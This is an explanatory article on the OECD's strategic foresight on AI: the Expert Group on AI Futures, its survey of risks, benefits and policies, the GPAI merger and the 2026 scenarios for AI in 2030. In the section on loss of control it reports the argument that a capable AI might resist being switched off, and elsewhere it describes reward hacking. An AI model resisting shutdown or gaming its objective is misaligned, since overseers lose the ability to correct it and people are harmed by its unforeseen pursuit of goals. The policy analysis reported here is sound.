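# OECD strategic foresight on AI and the Expert Group on AI Futures

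## Who does the OECD's foresight work on AI, and how the expert group was set up

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an international organisation of 38 member countries that promotes policies for economic and social well-being. It works mostly through research, comparisons between countries and standards that governments agree on, including the 2019 OECD AI Principles. Since 2022, some of its staff have studied how artificial intelligence (AI) may develop and what governments should do about it now. An outside advisory body, the Expert Group on AI Futures, joined them in July 2023. The main products are a November 2024 report that ranks future benefits, risks and policies, and a February 2026 paper with four scenarios for AI in 2030.

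The method is strategic foresight, the structured study of several plausible futures to improve decisions today. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written with the OECD, describes experts in the field as exploring plausible futures and developing strategies to prepare for them. A forecast, by contrast, estimates how likely a given outcome is. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) call their scenarios plausible but uncertain, "not predictions", and give none of them a probability. A government can use such scenarios to check whether a policy would work both if AI progress stalled and if it sped up, without first deciding which is more likely. The drawback is that nobody can later score the scenarios as they could a forecast.

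In June 2024, the OECD's foresight staff also presented an exercise with the forecasting company Hypermind. AI experts would estimate the probabilities of future benefits and risks, and the staff would compare the results with those of "superforecasters", people with a good forecasting record who need not know much about AI. According to the OECD's summary (2024) of that month's expert group meeting, the exercise was experimental and used a method new to the organisation.

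### The chain of bodies

Two teams in the OECD Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, run the work together. The Strategic Foresight Unit (SFU), in the Office of the Secretary-General, does foresight across subjects. The AI policy staff, in the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, run the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a website with data and analysis on AI policy. Until a reorganisation in mid-2024, the chain looked as follows, according to the OECD's concept note for the expert group and its terms of reference (2024) for the wider network of AI experts.

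| Body | Who sits on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Council | Ambassadors of member countries and the European Commission | Takes the organisation's decisions |
| Digital Policy Committee (before 2024, Committee on Digital Economy Policy) | Delegates of member and partner countries | Oversees digital policy work; renews the expert network's mandate every year |
| Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO) | Government delegates | Gives direction to the AI policy staff; reviews draft reports |
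| Secretariat (SFU and AI policy staff) | OECD employees | Drafts the papers and organises the meetings |
| Expert Group on AI Futures | Volunteers from governments, companies, universities and civil society | Advises |

AIGO began as an informal expert group on national AI policies, which the committee made an official body in early 2022. The Expert Group on AI Futures has not been made an official body. Under its terms of reference, it takes no official decisions and issues no official guidance, and its members do not represent the OECD. The Secretariat writes the reports, which should reflect the group's deliberations, and presents them to the government delegates.

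The scenarios paper by Hobbs and colleagues carries a notice that it should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its member countries, and that the opinions are the authors' own. All six authors are listed as OECD staff. Findings of this kind that newspapers credit to "OECD experts" usually come from a text that staff wrote and outside experts commented on.

### From a closed workshop to an expert group

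The earliest event on the OECD's *AI Futures* page is a roundtable with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on "AI by 2032", held on 11 January 2022. A closed workshop on 20 October 2022 had more influence on the later work. Duncan Cass-Beggs, then head of the SFU, and Karine Perset, head of the AI unit, convened it under an OECD initiative on "Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks". Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, so this strand of the work came as much from a project on catastrophe as from ordinary digital policy.

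Eleven outside experts took part, along with nine OECD staff. Four of the eleven worked at leading AI companies: Jack Clark at Anthropic, Jade Leung at OpenAI, and Joslyn Barnhart and Rohin Shah at DeepMind. Six came from think tanks, university centres and a philanthropic organisation. Several of these organisations, such as the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, are known for work on AI's long-term dangers. The eleventh was Conrad Tucker, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon.

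According to the OECD's summary of the workshop, the participants agreed that future AI could produce critical risks, possibly existential ones, and that governments should pay attention to them. Narrow systems could cause such harm as well as general ones. Many of the risks grow steadily as AI becomes more capable and more widely used, which was the experts' reason for acting early. Their examples were more down to earth than the initiative's title:

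- AI in weapons, particularly cyber weapons, and unreliable AI in chemical or nuclear plants;
- mass persuasion, and governments or companies that use AI to profile, manipulate or censor people;
- job losses, with programmers perhaps more exposed than low-wage workers;
- too much trust in flawed systems, and a slow spoiling of online data by AI output.

The experts expected developers to keep improving AI by using more data and computing power. Only a few large companies can pay for that, so those companies would continue to dominate. They could then make far-reaching decisions without being accountable to anyone, and governments would rush to write rules after each new model came out. The experts called this concentration of power a critical area for governments to work on. Four of them worked for companies of this kind, which gives the point some weight, although the summary doesn't identify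 which experts argued for it.

They also named a milestone on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at or above human level across a broad range of activities. The milestone would be reached when large models, trained further with rewards and penalties, began to act directly in the world, for example over the internet, as widely available AI agents now do.

The participants' agreement that these risks were worrying is weak evidence of expert opinion at large, because the OECD had picked a small group of people, most of whom already worried about them. The staff acknowledged this in a note under the participant list, describing the workshop as an initial scoping discussion with experts focused on long-term risks and promising broader input later.

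Three events on AI foresight and generative AI followed in the spring of 2023. The new expert group first met on 13 July. Its three co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who directs the Centre for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, then head of strategic foresight at Germany's labour ministry, which also supported the OECD's programme on AI and work. According to the OECD's summary of the first meeting, the group had 54 experts from at least 21 countries, about a third of them women. By June 2024 it had more than 65 members.

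The staff came to the first meeting with a work plan based on feedback from AIGO. The group would take stock of possible future benefits, risks and policies, and choose priorities among them for the coming year. It would then develop scenarios on the most important issues, compare the scenarios with existing governance to find gaps, and draw up recommendations for governments. After that it would set new priorities. The concept note also included plans for a capstone report with policy recommendations.

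### Whom the OECD chose

The co-chairs wrote in a July 2023 OECD announcement that they had spent several months selecting members with the two staff teams. They had looked for variety in gender, geography, field and position in current AI debates, and they promised to address any gaps. The later terms of reference add a formal process in which experts are nominated by governments and by four recognised bodies representing business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community. The co-chairs decide whom to invite, and the Secretariat can bring in others where expertise or balance is missing. Members serve renewable one-year terms.

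The participant list of the first meeting has fifty names, not counting four OECD staff. Seven of the fifty worked at technology companies (DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony), six were government or European Commission officials, and about sixteen came from universities and academic research institutes. Most of the rest worked for think tanks, foundations and advocacy groups. The participants were a much broader mix than at the workshop. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Daniel Leufer of Access Now, for instance, come from organisations that concentrate on harms AI is already causing. Still, seven of the workshop's eleven outside experts returned. One of them, Hamish Hobbs, had attended the workshop in 2022 for Longview Philanthropy. By 2023 he also advised the SFU, and he later drafted the 2026 scenarios as a member of its staff.

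Nobody on the list came from a trade union, although job losses were among the risks under discussion. All the listed affiliations are to organisations based in North America, Europe, Israel, Japan or Australia. Some members raised the geographical problem themselves at that first meeting. They warned against the OECD making the standards and developing countries becoming "standard takers", when those countries might well prefer other ways of governing AI.

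The terms of service probably favour people whose employers can spare them, because the OECD pays members nothing for their time and, except in unusual cases, nothing for travel. Members must also avoid conflicts of interest and may withdraw from discussions where they have one. It is hard to see how these rules could work for an employee of OpenAI or Meta, since the group's whole subject is what governments should do about AI.

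The co-chairs turned to public consultation to address the limits of any such list, offering outsiders "a virtual seat at the table". In 2024, the OECD ran a public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI (levels of risk or capability at which stricter measures would apply) and surveyed its own expert network on the same topic. The survey had 166 participants and the consultation had 45.

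### Working rules and the handling of disagreement

Under the concept note, the group was to meet for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. At that pace it would have met about a dozen times by March 2025, but it met seven times, with surveys and written comments in between. Meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The OECD publishes unattributed summaries. The third meeting, a scenario exercise in November 2023, is an exception, with named speakers and a video. The OECD's list of meeting summaries has no entry for the fourth meeting.

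The members agreed at the start that their discussions and publications should show diverging views, without forcing a consensus. Some saw open-source models as a counterweight to proprietary ones, while others thought they would make misuse easier. Some wanted to draft policy recommendations, while others wanted to settle the underlying values first. Members also disagreed about whether AGI is a realistic prospect and how much attention it deserves compared with present harms.

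Under the written rules of July 2024, co-chairs aim for full consensus, in which nobody objects. They may accept "rough" consensus, which requires a broad majority, but the minimum is only half the participants plus one. In a group of 66, 34 members could in principle approve a text that 32 oppose. The Secretariat reports the disagreement neutrally only if both kinds of consensus fail. According to the OECD's summary (2025) of the November 2024 meeting, members were still asking for a clear procedure, and one expert suggested publishing the distribution of responses instead of a common position. Publishing the distribution seems the better rule for a body that only advises, since governments lose nothing by learning that its members disagree.

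The June 2024 summary reports a dispute about AGI. Several members wanted a dedicated workstream on it, while others thought the subject already took up too much room, and one argued that big technology companies often drive the discussion to help raise money. Because the speakers are anonymous, readers cannot tell whether company staff or their critics took either side. The November summary reports no such dispute, but Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* says participants were notably divided over the risks of AGI, and most hesitated to make loss of human control a near-term focus. Emerj is the research firm of Daniel Faggella, a member who attended. This is one member's account, and it may include discussion from the conference held on the two days before. If it is accurate, the summaries had become less reliable in recording disagreement within eighteen months.

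### The merger with GPAI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in 2020 with fifteen founding members as an initiative separate from the OECD, which hosted its secretariat. After talks on a new hosting agreement failed in 2023, GPAI's members chose to join forces with the OECD rather than move the secretariat elsewhere. The OECD (2024) announced the integrated partnership in July 2024, initially with 44 countries.

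The main change under the merger plan (GPAI, 2024) is that a Plenary of all members reviews, approves and declassifies reports by consensus. Non-OECD countries have the same rights as OECD countries. A smaller Steering Group prepares proposals but does not make decisions, and a ministerial Council, separate from the OECD Council, gives general direction. Co-chairs of expert groups attend the Plenary as observers and sit on the Steering Group, so they have regular contact with governments but no vote. The plan also merged GPAI's experts with the OECD's network, and the combined community now has over 500 members.

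The merger partly remedies the "standard takers" problem. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* page lists 46 countries and the European Union as members. Eight of the 46 are outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Hobbs and colleagues thank nine national delegations for their input to the foresight work, including those of Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. But Senegal is the only African member, and China is not a member. New entrants gain an equal say over future work, but they must pay €20,000 a year and first adhere to the OECD's existing Recommendation on AI, which others wrote.

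### The group since 2025

The last meeting with a published summary took place on 17 March 2025. According to the OECD's summary (2025), Russell, Rossi and Schönstein were still the co-chairs, and no later co-chairs are on record. Schönstein had by then moved to the German Federal Chancellery. The group had so many members that full meetings left little room for detailed contributions, so it planned sub-groups on scenarios for AI capabilities and on agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals and take actions with some autonomy.

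The capabilities work fed into the February 2026 paper, which acknowledges comments from the group's members. Those comments probably date from 2025, as the analysis uses information up to October of that year. Work on agentic AI appears to have moved to a separate Expert Group on Agentic AI, which the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* credits with the resulting report.

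It is unclear whether the Expert Group on AI Futures still meets. The OECD's list of summaries had no newer entries in January 2026. On 4 December 2026, the menu above *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* on the OECD's AI website still listed "AI Futures" as a priority issue, but a menu entry is weak evidence of activity. The group may have switched to written comments and sub-groups, or it may have lapsed after the scenarios were finished.

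## How the group ranked future benefits, risks and policies

The expert group's first big task was to cut a long list of possible AI futures down to a few priorities. To do this, the Secretariat opened a survey of the members in August 2023. The results contributed to a November 2024 report with ten benefits, ten risks and ten policies for governments to concentrate on.

### Collecting the items

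The staff took candidate items from their own research and from earlier events and roundtables. Members then reviewed the draft list in their own time, validating items and suggesting others. According to the OECD's summary of the second meeting, held in September 2023, the final survey had 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 "solutions", meaning policies and other measures. By June 2024, the OECD counted 125 items: 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options. The staff had probably merged or dropped a few overlapping items.

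The final lists include 10 of 21 benefits, 10 of 38 risks and 10 of 66 policies. Because a smaller share of the risks made the list, and members rated risks as somewhat more important than benefits in the early results, some risks that were left out may have scored higher than benefits that were included.

### Two scores for each item

Members rated every item from 0 to 10, once for importance and once for actionability. The importance score is a member's view of how much governments should focus on the item, weighing the size of its possible impact together with the probability. The actionability score is how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve, assuming the political will exists. For this second score, the staff suggested thinking about the next 10 to 20 years. They gave members these reference points:

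| Score | Importance | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not important in any way | Governments can do nothing meaningful, even together |
| 2 | Marginal importance | |
| 4 | Somewhat important | |
| 5 | | Governments have some influence, but success may be partial, uncertain or unusually demanding |
| 6 | Important, but not among the most important issues | |
| 8 | Among the most important issues | |
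| 10 | The most important issue | Like-minded governments are nearly certain to succeed almost entirely |

The importance score combines a member's judgements of a harm's size and its probability in one number. A member who sees a small chance of an enormous disaster may give the same 7 as one who is nearly certain of a moderate harm. When two members give different scores, the numbers don't show whether they disagree about size or probability. The distinction matters to governments because better evidence can sometimes settle a dispute about probability, while disputes about severity are often about values.

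Actionability has a different weakness, because it leaves out much of what makes policy hard. At the September meeting, one member listed four conditions for governments to regulate AI well: technical capacity and money, the legal power to impose penalties, enough international cooperation to stop activity from moving elsewhere, and political support. The survey assumed political support. It also covered only like-minded countries, so a high score for slowing an AI race would have little bearing on a race against other countries. Some members wanted funding measured separately instead of within the actionability score, and they pointed out that the survey did not explicitly mention adoption by businesses, cities and communities.

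Members also did not rate how fast a change would come. Some objected that speed matters even when the expected impact is the same, because people and institutions can respond better to gradual change. The Secretariat replied that it would look at time horizons in later "super forecasting" work. It later planned this exercise with Hypermind, but the invitations were not due until July 2024, almost a year after the survey opened, so the exercise could not inform the ratings.

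Some members also found the survey too long, at least for a wider audience. It had 131 items with two scores each, so a full response required 262 ratings. At ten seconds per rating, that would take about 44 minutes. Ten seconds is also not much time to judge the probability or impact of something like mass manipulation. Tired respondents tend to give every item a similar score, which makes the items harder to rank.

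Some members objected that people favour what they already know, and that items on AI safety may have scored well because the concept is one people can grasp. Familiarity could also explain why risks scored higher than benefits. This is plausible, but the scores cannot show whether it is true, because many members work on AI safety and may have good reasons to rate it highly. A second survey, of experts from other fields, would help to separate the effect of familiarity from that of knowledge. Members suggested that the OECD write a handful of visions of the future to ground people's thinking. The staff replied that later work would have a narrower focus and make more use of hypothetical scenarios.

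The September summary omits the number of respondents and the scores because answers were still arriving. Given the group's size at the time, the averages rest on about sixty responses at most. If forty members had answered, and their scores for an item typically lay about 2 points from the average, the margin of error would be about 0.6 points either way, assuming the forty were a random sample of a larger pool of experts. The items just above and below tenth place could easily lie within that margin. The members were not a random sample, so the exact order is even less reliable.

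### Four quadrants

The staff plotted the items on a chart by importance and actionability. This sorted them into four groups, three of which the staff later renamed.

| Importance | Actionability | First name | Later name |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low-hanging fruit | Policy opportunities |
| High | Low | Dedicated attention needed | Heightened attention needed |
| Low | High | Nice to haves | Unchanged |
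| Low | Low | Not worth it | Not high priority |

Members worried that readers would take low actionability to mean low priority, when it only means that experts expect action to be difficult. An important problem that governments don't yet know how to solve may deserve more money and research than an easy one. The Secretariat promised to explain this in its reports, and the new names sound a little less dismissive.

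At the same meeting, however, the staff filtered items by actionability themselves. To draft desirable and undesirable futures for the group's scenario work, they took the top fifth of items by importance and kept those in the upper half for actionability. This removed important items that looked hard to act on, which is close to the mistake members had warned about.

### Measuring disagreement

Since the members came from such different backgrounds, the staff also calculated the variance of the scores for each item. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and a higher figure means more disagreement. In a hypothetical example, five members all rate one item 8 and rate another 10, 10, 10, 5 and 5. Both items have a mean of 8, so they would tie in a ranking by averages, even though the group is split on the second. The variance shows this difference. It is 0 for the first item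 and 6 for the second, whose squared distances from the mean are 4, 4, 4, 9 and 9.

The variance in members' scores does not show why they disagreed. Members proposed three ways to find out. The first was to repeat the survey later to see whether opinions had changed, and the OECD staff said they would consider whether this was feasible and useful. The second was to discuss the items with the highest variance, which the staff agreed to do in later meetings and scenario exercises. The third was to follow the Oxford Process, in which scholars debate a scientific controversy until they agree on a fair description of their disagreement. The staff instead offered to send members drafts of future publications so that they could check whether they describe the debates fairly. This protects members from being misrepresented, but it does less than the Oxford Process would to uncover the assumptions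 behind their scores.

### Loss of control and artificial general intelligence

Respondents were most clearly split on the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter of the OECD's Digital Economy Outlook, reports that some rated it among the most important risks and others among the least. Yet respondents ranked a closely related problem, the lack of robust methods for aligning AI with human values, among the most important.

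These results are compatible, because a member can think that alignment methods are inadequate, given that today's systems already pursue badly chosen goals, and still consider a loss of human control far-fetched. In the chapter, the staff set out the argument for taking that risk seriously, which starts from the fact that AI can reach a goal in ways its developers did not foresee. A highly capable system might develop its own subgoals, and it might resist being switched off because that would stop it from reaching its main goal. If such systems learned to improve themselves, events could move too quickly for people to keep control.

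Sceptics reply that this requires AGI, which they consider hypothetical and perhaps extremely hard to build. They call the worry premature and say the field lacks agreed definitions. The staff added that there were few peer-reviewed articles and no suitable modelling techniques. The disagreement is therefore largely about what AI will be able to do and when, and the survey had no separate question on either.

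Ranking risks by their average rating puts those that members disagree about at a disadvantage. If three members rate a risk 10 and two rate it 1, its average is 6.4, so it ranks below a risk that everybody rates 7. Loss of control is not a separate item among the ten risks in the 2024 report. It appears only indirectly, through misaligned objectives and their "possible catastrophic consequences". This may be acceptable for a list meant to show common ground, but a government preparing for extreme events should also look at the contested items.

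In June 2024, the co-chairs and staff proposed examining such disagreements in the group's second year, with loss of control as their example. One participant suggested instead giving priority to the risks with the best empirical support and the largest impact. Evidence would have been a useful third score in the survey, but it could not have replaced the other two because it would have lowered the ranking of risks that have not happened yet.

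### The three lists of ten

The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) appeared on 14 November, the day of the group's sixth meeting. The staff had planned two reports, one on milestones, risks and benefits and another on solutions. The table gives the three lists in shortened form, and items in the same row don't correspond to each other.

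| Benefits | Risks | Policy priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Faster scientific progress | More sophisticated cyberattacks | Clearer rules, including on liability for AI harms |
| Economic growth and productivity | Manipulation, disinformation and fraud, with harm to democracy | "Red lines" for certain uses of AI |
| Less poverty and inequality | Races to develop AI that neglect safety | Disclosure of key information about AI systems |
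| Better answers to global problems such as climate change | Harm from inadequate alignment with human preferences and values | Risk management throughout an AI system's life |
| Better decisions, sense-making and forecasting | Concentration of power | Less harmful competition in AI development |
| Better production and distribution of information | Minor and serious incidents in critical systems | Research on AI safety and trustworthiness |
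| Better healthcare and education | Invasive surveillance and loss of privacy | Education and retraining for workers |
| Better jobs | Governance that cannot keep up with AI | A stronger role for civil society |
| Empowered citizens and civil society | AI systems that people cannot explain or hold to account | Limits on excessive concentration of power |
| More transparent and better-run institutions | More inequality and poverty | Targeted action to obtain specific benefits |

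Several subjects appear on more than one list. AI may reduce inequality or increase it, depending on who receives the gains. It may also relieve people of dull and dangerous tasks, or help employers monitor workers. The risks also overlap. The OECD's *AI's potential futures*, a blog post about the report, describes opaque systems as a risk that can make many of the others worse. Members rated the risks one by one, so the scores don't reflect how much would be gained by tackling a cause that several risks share.

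### The risks closest to AI safety

AI helps cyberattackers by automating work that used to need skill, such as writing convincing phishing messages, and it can find weaknesses in systems as critical as an energy grid. More people can then carry out attacks, and skilled attackers can do more. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), written with the consultancy Accenture, describes AI as enabling more sophisticated attacks but also as strengthening defence. How serious the risk becomes will depend on the balance between the two, which a list of risks doesn't show because it omits the benefits for defence.

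Races to develop AI are a risk because a company or country that stops to test its systems may fall behind one that doesn't. Each may cut its testing short even if it would prefer that everyone test carefully. The OECD therefore wants governments to agree on global safety standards that would reduce the advantage of being careless.

The alignment problem starts with the difficulty of stating what people want. In the blog post's example, a system that sorts job applications may repeat the discrimination in a company's past hiring decisions if it learns from them. In the Digital Economy Outlook chapter, the OECD also discusses reward hacking, where a system finds an unforeseen way to score well on its objective. For instance, a social media algorithm meant to keep users engaged may promote extreme views because they hold people's attention. Such failures become more dangerous as systems gain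 autonomy.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, suggests that progress in safety was still not keeping up with capabilities a year after the OECD's report. In it, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy calls the science of alignment and control "mostly nonexistent". That view is unusually harsh, given how much alignment research exists. The point about testing is harder to dismiss, because present tests mostly look for dangers that people have already thought of, and a system more capable than its designers could pose others.

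Concentration of power was already a main concern at the 2022 workshop because so few companies can pay for the computing that advanced AI requires. According to the blog post, some experts also fear that these companies could use their control of the market to gain political power, leading to widespread surveillance or even authoritarian rule.

Members wanted governments to control dangerous models and to prevent concentrations of power, and the staff noted in September 2023 that opinions converged on both. The two aims can conflict, because the large companies that already dominate can most easily meet strict conditions for training advanced models. At the group's first meeting, one member had asked for a framework to analyse trade-offs, but the survey had no way of recording them.

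Incidents in critical systems range from a wrong diagnosis or a traffic accident to a collapse of financial markets or a failure of the water supply. An unreliable AI system in a critical role can cause one without being advanced or malicious, so people on both sides of the dispute about AGI take this risk seriously.

### Liability, red lines and safety research

Interim results show which policies members preferred before the staff wrote the final list. The OECD named five solutions that they agreed were the most important:

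- liability rules for harm caused by AI;
- a requirement that AI systems disclose that they are AI when they interact with people;
- research on evaluating AI systems and preventing accidents and misuse;
- red lines, such as bans on certain uses or outputs;
- controlled training and deployment of high-risk models.

Moratoriums or bans on advanced AI and international declarations about the risks of AGI had less support. Most of the five reappear in the 2024 report in some form. Controlled training and deployment is not listed separately among the ten priorities, although it would put the most direct limits on AI companies. The staff may have included it under risk management, or it may have lost support when the later responses came in.

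Liability rules determine who pays when an AI system causes harm. They reduce uncertainty for developers, businesses and consumers, and give companies a financial reason to be careful. They are less useful against the worst risks on the list, because no company could pay for a national power failure or a financial collapse, and compensation comes only after the damage.

Published accounts differ on how strict the recommended red lines are. According to the blog post, governments should explicitly ban applications that can severely infringe human rights or are prone to misuse. According to DataGuidance's *International*, a legal news item about the report, governments should "consider approaches to restrict or prevent" certain systems, which they could do without banning anything. At the November 2024 meeting, one expert called the subject timely because the first provisions of the European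 Union's AI Act were due to take effect in February 2025. The same expert warned that bans can also block useful applications, and suggested studying such side effects.

Safety research covers alignment, methods for explaining what a model does, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Several of the other priorities depend on it. Risk management, for example, requires measuring risk, and the OECD's survey on thresholds for advanced AI found a lack of reliable methods for doing so. If governments legally require testing before good tests exist, companies could comply without making anything safer.

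### The gap analysis

For the 2024 report, the staff also compared the priorities with existing policies to find out where governments had begun to act and where gaps might remain, as co-chair Francesca Rossi explained to members that June. The blog post mentions two of the gaps: governments need to invest more in their own capacity for foresight on AI, and policymakers could give more thought to a future in which highly advanced AI displaces labour and fundamentally changes wages and employment. Retraining, the usual response to job losses, depends on other jobs being available.

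In 2024, the OECD's policy database already held over 1,000 AI policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, more than 354 of them on guidance and regulation. In the Digital Economy Outlook chapter, the OECD still raised unresolved questions, such as how regulators will enforce the new rules and how rules can cover general-purpose models that people use in ways nobody planned. It also warned that companies could exploit differences in how countries treat high-risk uses.

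A comparison of this kind is good for finding subjects that governments have ignored, but much less useful for judging whether existing policies work, particularly when the rules are new. The first provisions of the AI Act, Europe's main AI law, took effect about three months after the report came out, so the staff could review the law's text but not its results.

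## How the four scenarios for AI in 2030 were built

The expert group's earliest descriptions of the future came from its survey. In September 2023, OECD staff turned the survey items they had selected as important and actionable into short descriptions of desirable and undesirable futures. The OECD's summary of that month's meeting lists six of each, which are arranged by subject below.

| Subject | Desirable future | Undesirable future |
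|---|---|---|
| High-risk models | Controlled training and deployment | No governance |
| Technical tools for safe and ethical AI | Strong | Lacking |
| Relations between countries | Cooperation on safe and ethical AI | A race to the bottom that prevents shared rules |
| Benefits of AI | Widely distributed | Reserved for a select few |
| Power | Controls on excessive concentration | Harmful concentration through AI |
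| Public oversight | An empowered public and strong civil society | |
| Misuse | | Frequent, by malicious actors |

The staff wanted to find policies that would make the good futures more likely, so they had reason to prefer items that governments can influence. But governments also have to prepare for events they can't prevent. The twelve descriptions don't specify how capable AI becomes, which matters because a race between companies that sell chatbots is a different problem from one between companies whose systems can replace most of their researchers.

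### From the dispute over AGI to levels of capability

In June 2024, members of the Expert Group disagreed about AGI. Those who wanted a workstream on it asked what governments should do if AGI arrived by 2027 or sooner, as some experts and company leaders predicted. Others questioned whether AGI was a coherent concept. According to the OECD's summary, one member proposed studying "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities advance dramatically but old faults remain, such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

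By November 2024, the group had agreed to concentrate on scenarios. The OECD's summary describes two strands, one on how AI capabilities may evolve and another on how they could affect areas such as healthcare and education. Scenarios about capability suited both sides of the AGI dispute, because AGI could be one possible level among several. The meeting summaries give a more practical reason for the narrow focus and don't link it to the dispute.

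In March 2025, co-chair Michael Schönstein presented four levels of AI progress, which were a plateau and incremental, substantial and transformative advances. Several members objected that these mostly followed a single line of progress, while AI futures could also differ in how well systems share human values, how reliable they are, who controls the leading models and how widely people use them. Other members replied that scenarios need firm limits to be rigorous and comparable. According to the OECD's summary, the group compromised by agreeing to start with the technical capabilities of the most advanced models and add the social and political variables later.

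The proposed target year was 2035. Members questioned it because AI might advance extremely fast, and policymakers needed to know what could happen by 2030. They agreed that several dates would be useful, for example 2027, 2030 and 2035, but the four published scenarios all describe 2030. The March plan also included an assessment of each scenario's relative likelihood and policy implications, but the paper includes neither.

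### Literature, interviews and drivers

For the February 2026 paper, Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research literature, interviewed experts, extrapolated trends and used several foresight methods, including driver mapping, which identifies the forces that could speed up or slow down a development. Their information on AI capabilities ends in October 2025.

Eight of the nine interviewed experts worked at universities, including Stuart Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the ninth worked at the UK's AI Security Institute. None worked for an AI company, so the interviews avoided commercial interests but also lacked first-hand knowledge of companies' unreleased models. The Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed the draft scenarios.

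The main driver is scale. The computing power used to train frontier models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010, and the cost of that computing power rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. If computing power kept growing at this rate, developers in 2030 could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Electricity supply would start to limit growth at around that time.

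Better algorithms also matter, because between 2012 and 2023 they halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A third driver is AI's own contribution to AI research. The evidence on this conflicted. Coding assistants helped developers complete tasks 26% faster in one set of trials, but slowed experienced developers by about 20% in another trial.

### What happens in each scenario

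The staff scored each scenario on the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales on which level 5 means roughly human-level ability. AI researchers, psychologists and other experts developed the indicators. The current scores appeared in mid-2025 but describe AI in late 2024, so they were already old when the staff used them as a starting point.

| Ability | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
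|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

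Metacognition is a system's ability to monitor its own reasoning and to know what it does not know.

In "Progress Stalls", the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They handle short, clearly described tasks but still hallucinate and lose track of longer ones. Developers may have reached the limits of their methods, or investors may have withdrawn. The staff compare this plateau to passenger aircraft speeds, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Their main argument against the scenario is that at least some useful new algorithms are likely to appear within five years.

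In "Progress Slows", useful AI assistants can complete tasks that would take a person hours or days, while people define the tasks and check important decisions. Larger models still improve performance, but by less than developers hoped, so investors become less willing to fund further growth. Progress in antibiotics slowed in the same way after the 1960s, once researchers had made the easy discoveries.

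In "Progress Continues", people set the goals and limits, and AI systems carry out digital projects that would take a professional roughly a month. The systems can't learn continuously as people do, but large working memories, databases and regular retraining bring them fairly close. Robots manage some complex tasks outside factories and warehouses. For this to happen, computing power must keep growing and new algorithms must keep appearing at roughly the same rate as before, much as Moore's law held for computer chips over five decades.

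"Progress Accelerates" adds new breakthroughs and assumes that AI contributes increasingly to its own development. AI systems match or surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks and pursue broad strategic goals, which they revise when circumstances change. Robots still largely lag behind people. The historical parallel is DNA sequencing, which new methods made cheaper at an increasing rate. Shortages of energy or computing power for experiments could prevent this acceleration even if AI wrote all the code.

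### Working out the task horizons

The staff also gave each scenario a set of task horizons. A task horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do by how long those tasks take a human expert. The data came from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, test the AI on the same tasks and fit a curve to the results, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% horizon is the task length, measured in human time rather than the AI's working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

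| Task | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time | Stalls | Slows | Continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 12 hours | 2.5 months | 1 day | Over 1 month | 1 month |
| Mathematics | 2 hours | 2.9 months | 3 hours | 17 days | Over 1 month |
| Software engineering | 2.3 hours | 7 months | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days |
| Driving without human help | 1.6 hours | 20 months | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day |
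| Computer use | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Over 1 month |
| Web navigation | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days |

In "Progress Accelerates", every horizon is longer than a month except the one for driving, which is one day. The entry for science questions under "Progress Continues" must be an error, because slower progress can't lead to a longer horizon.

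The software figures start from OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 137 minutes. The annex also gives this as 217 minutes, evidently a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes. "Stalls" doubles the figure to 274 minutes, about four and a half hours. For "Continues", the published result fits a period of 56 months to mid-2030, which allows eight doublings of seven months each and gives 137 × 2⁸ = 35,072 minutes, or 585 hours.

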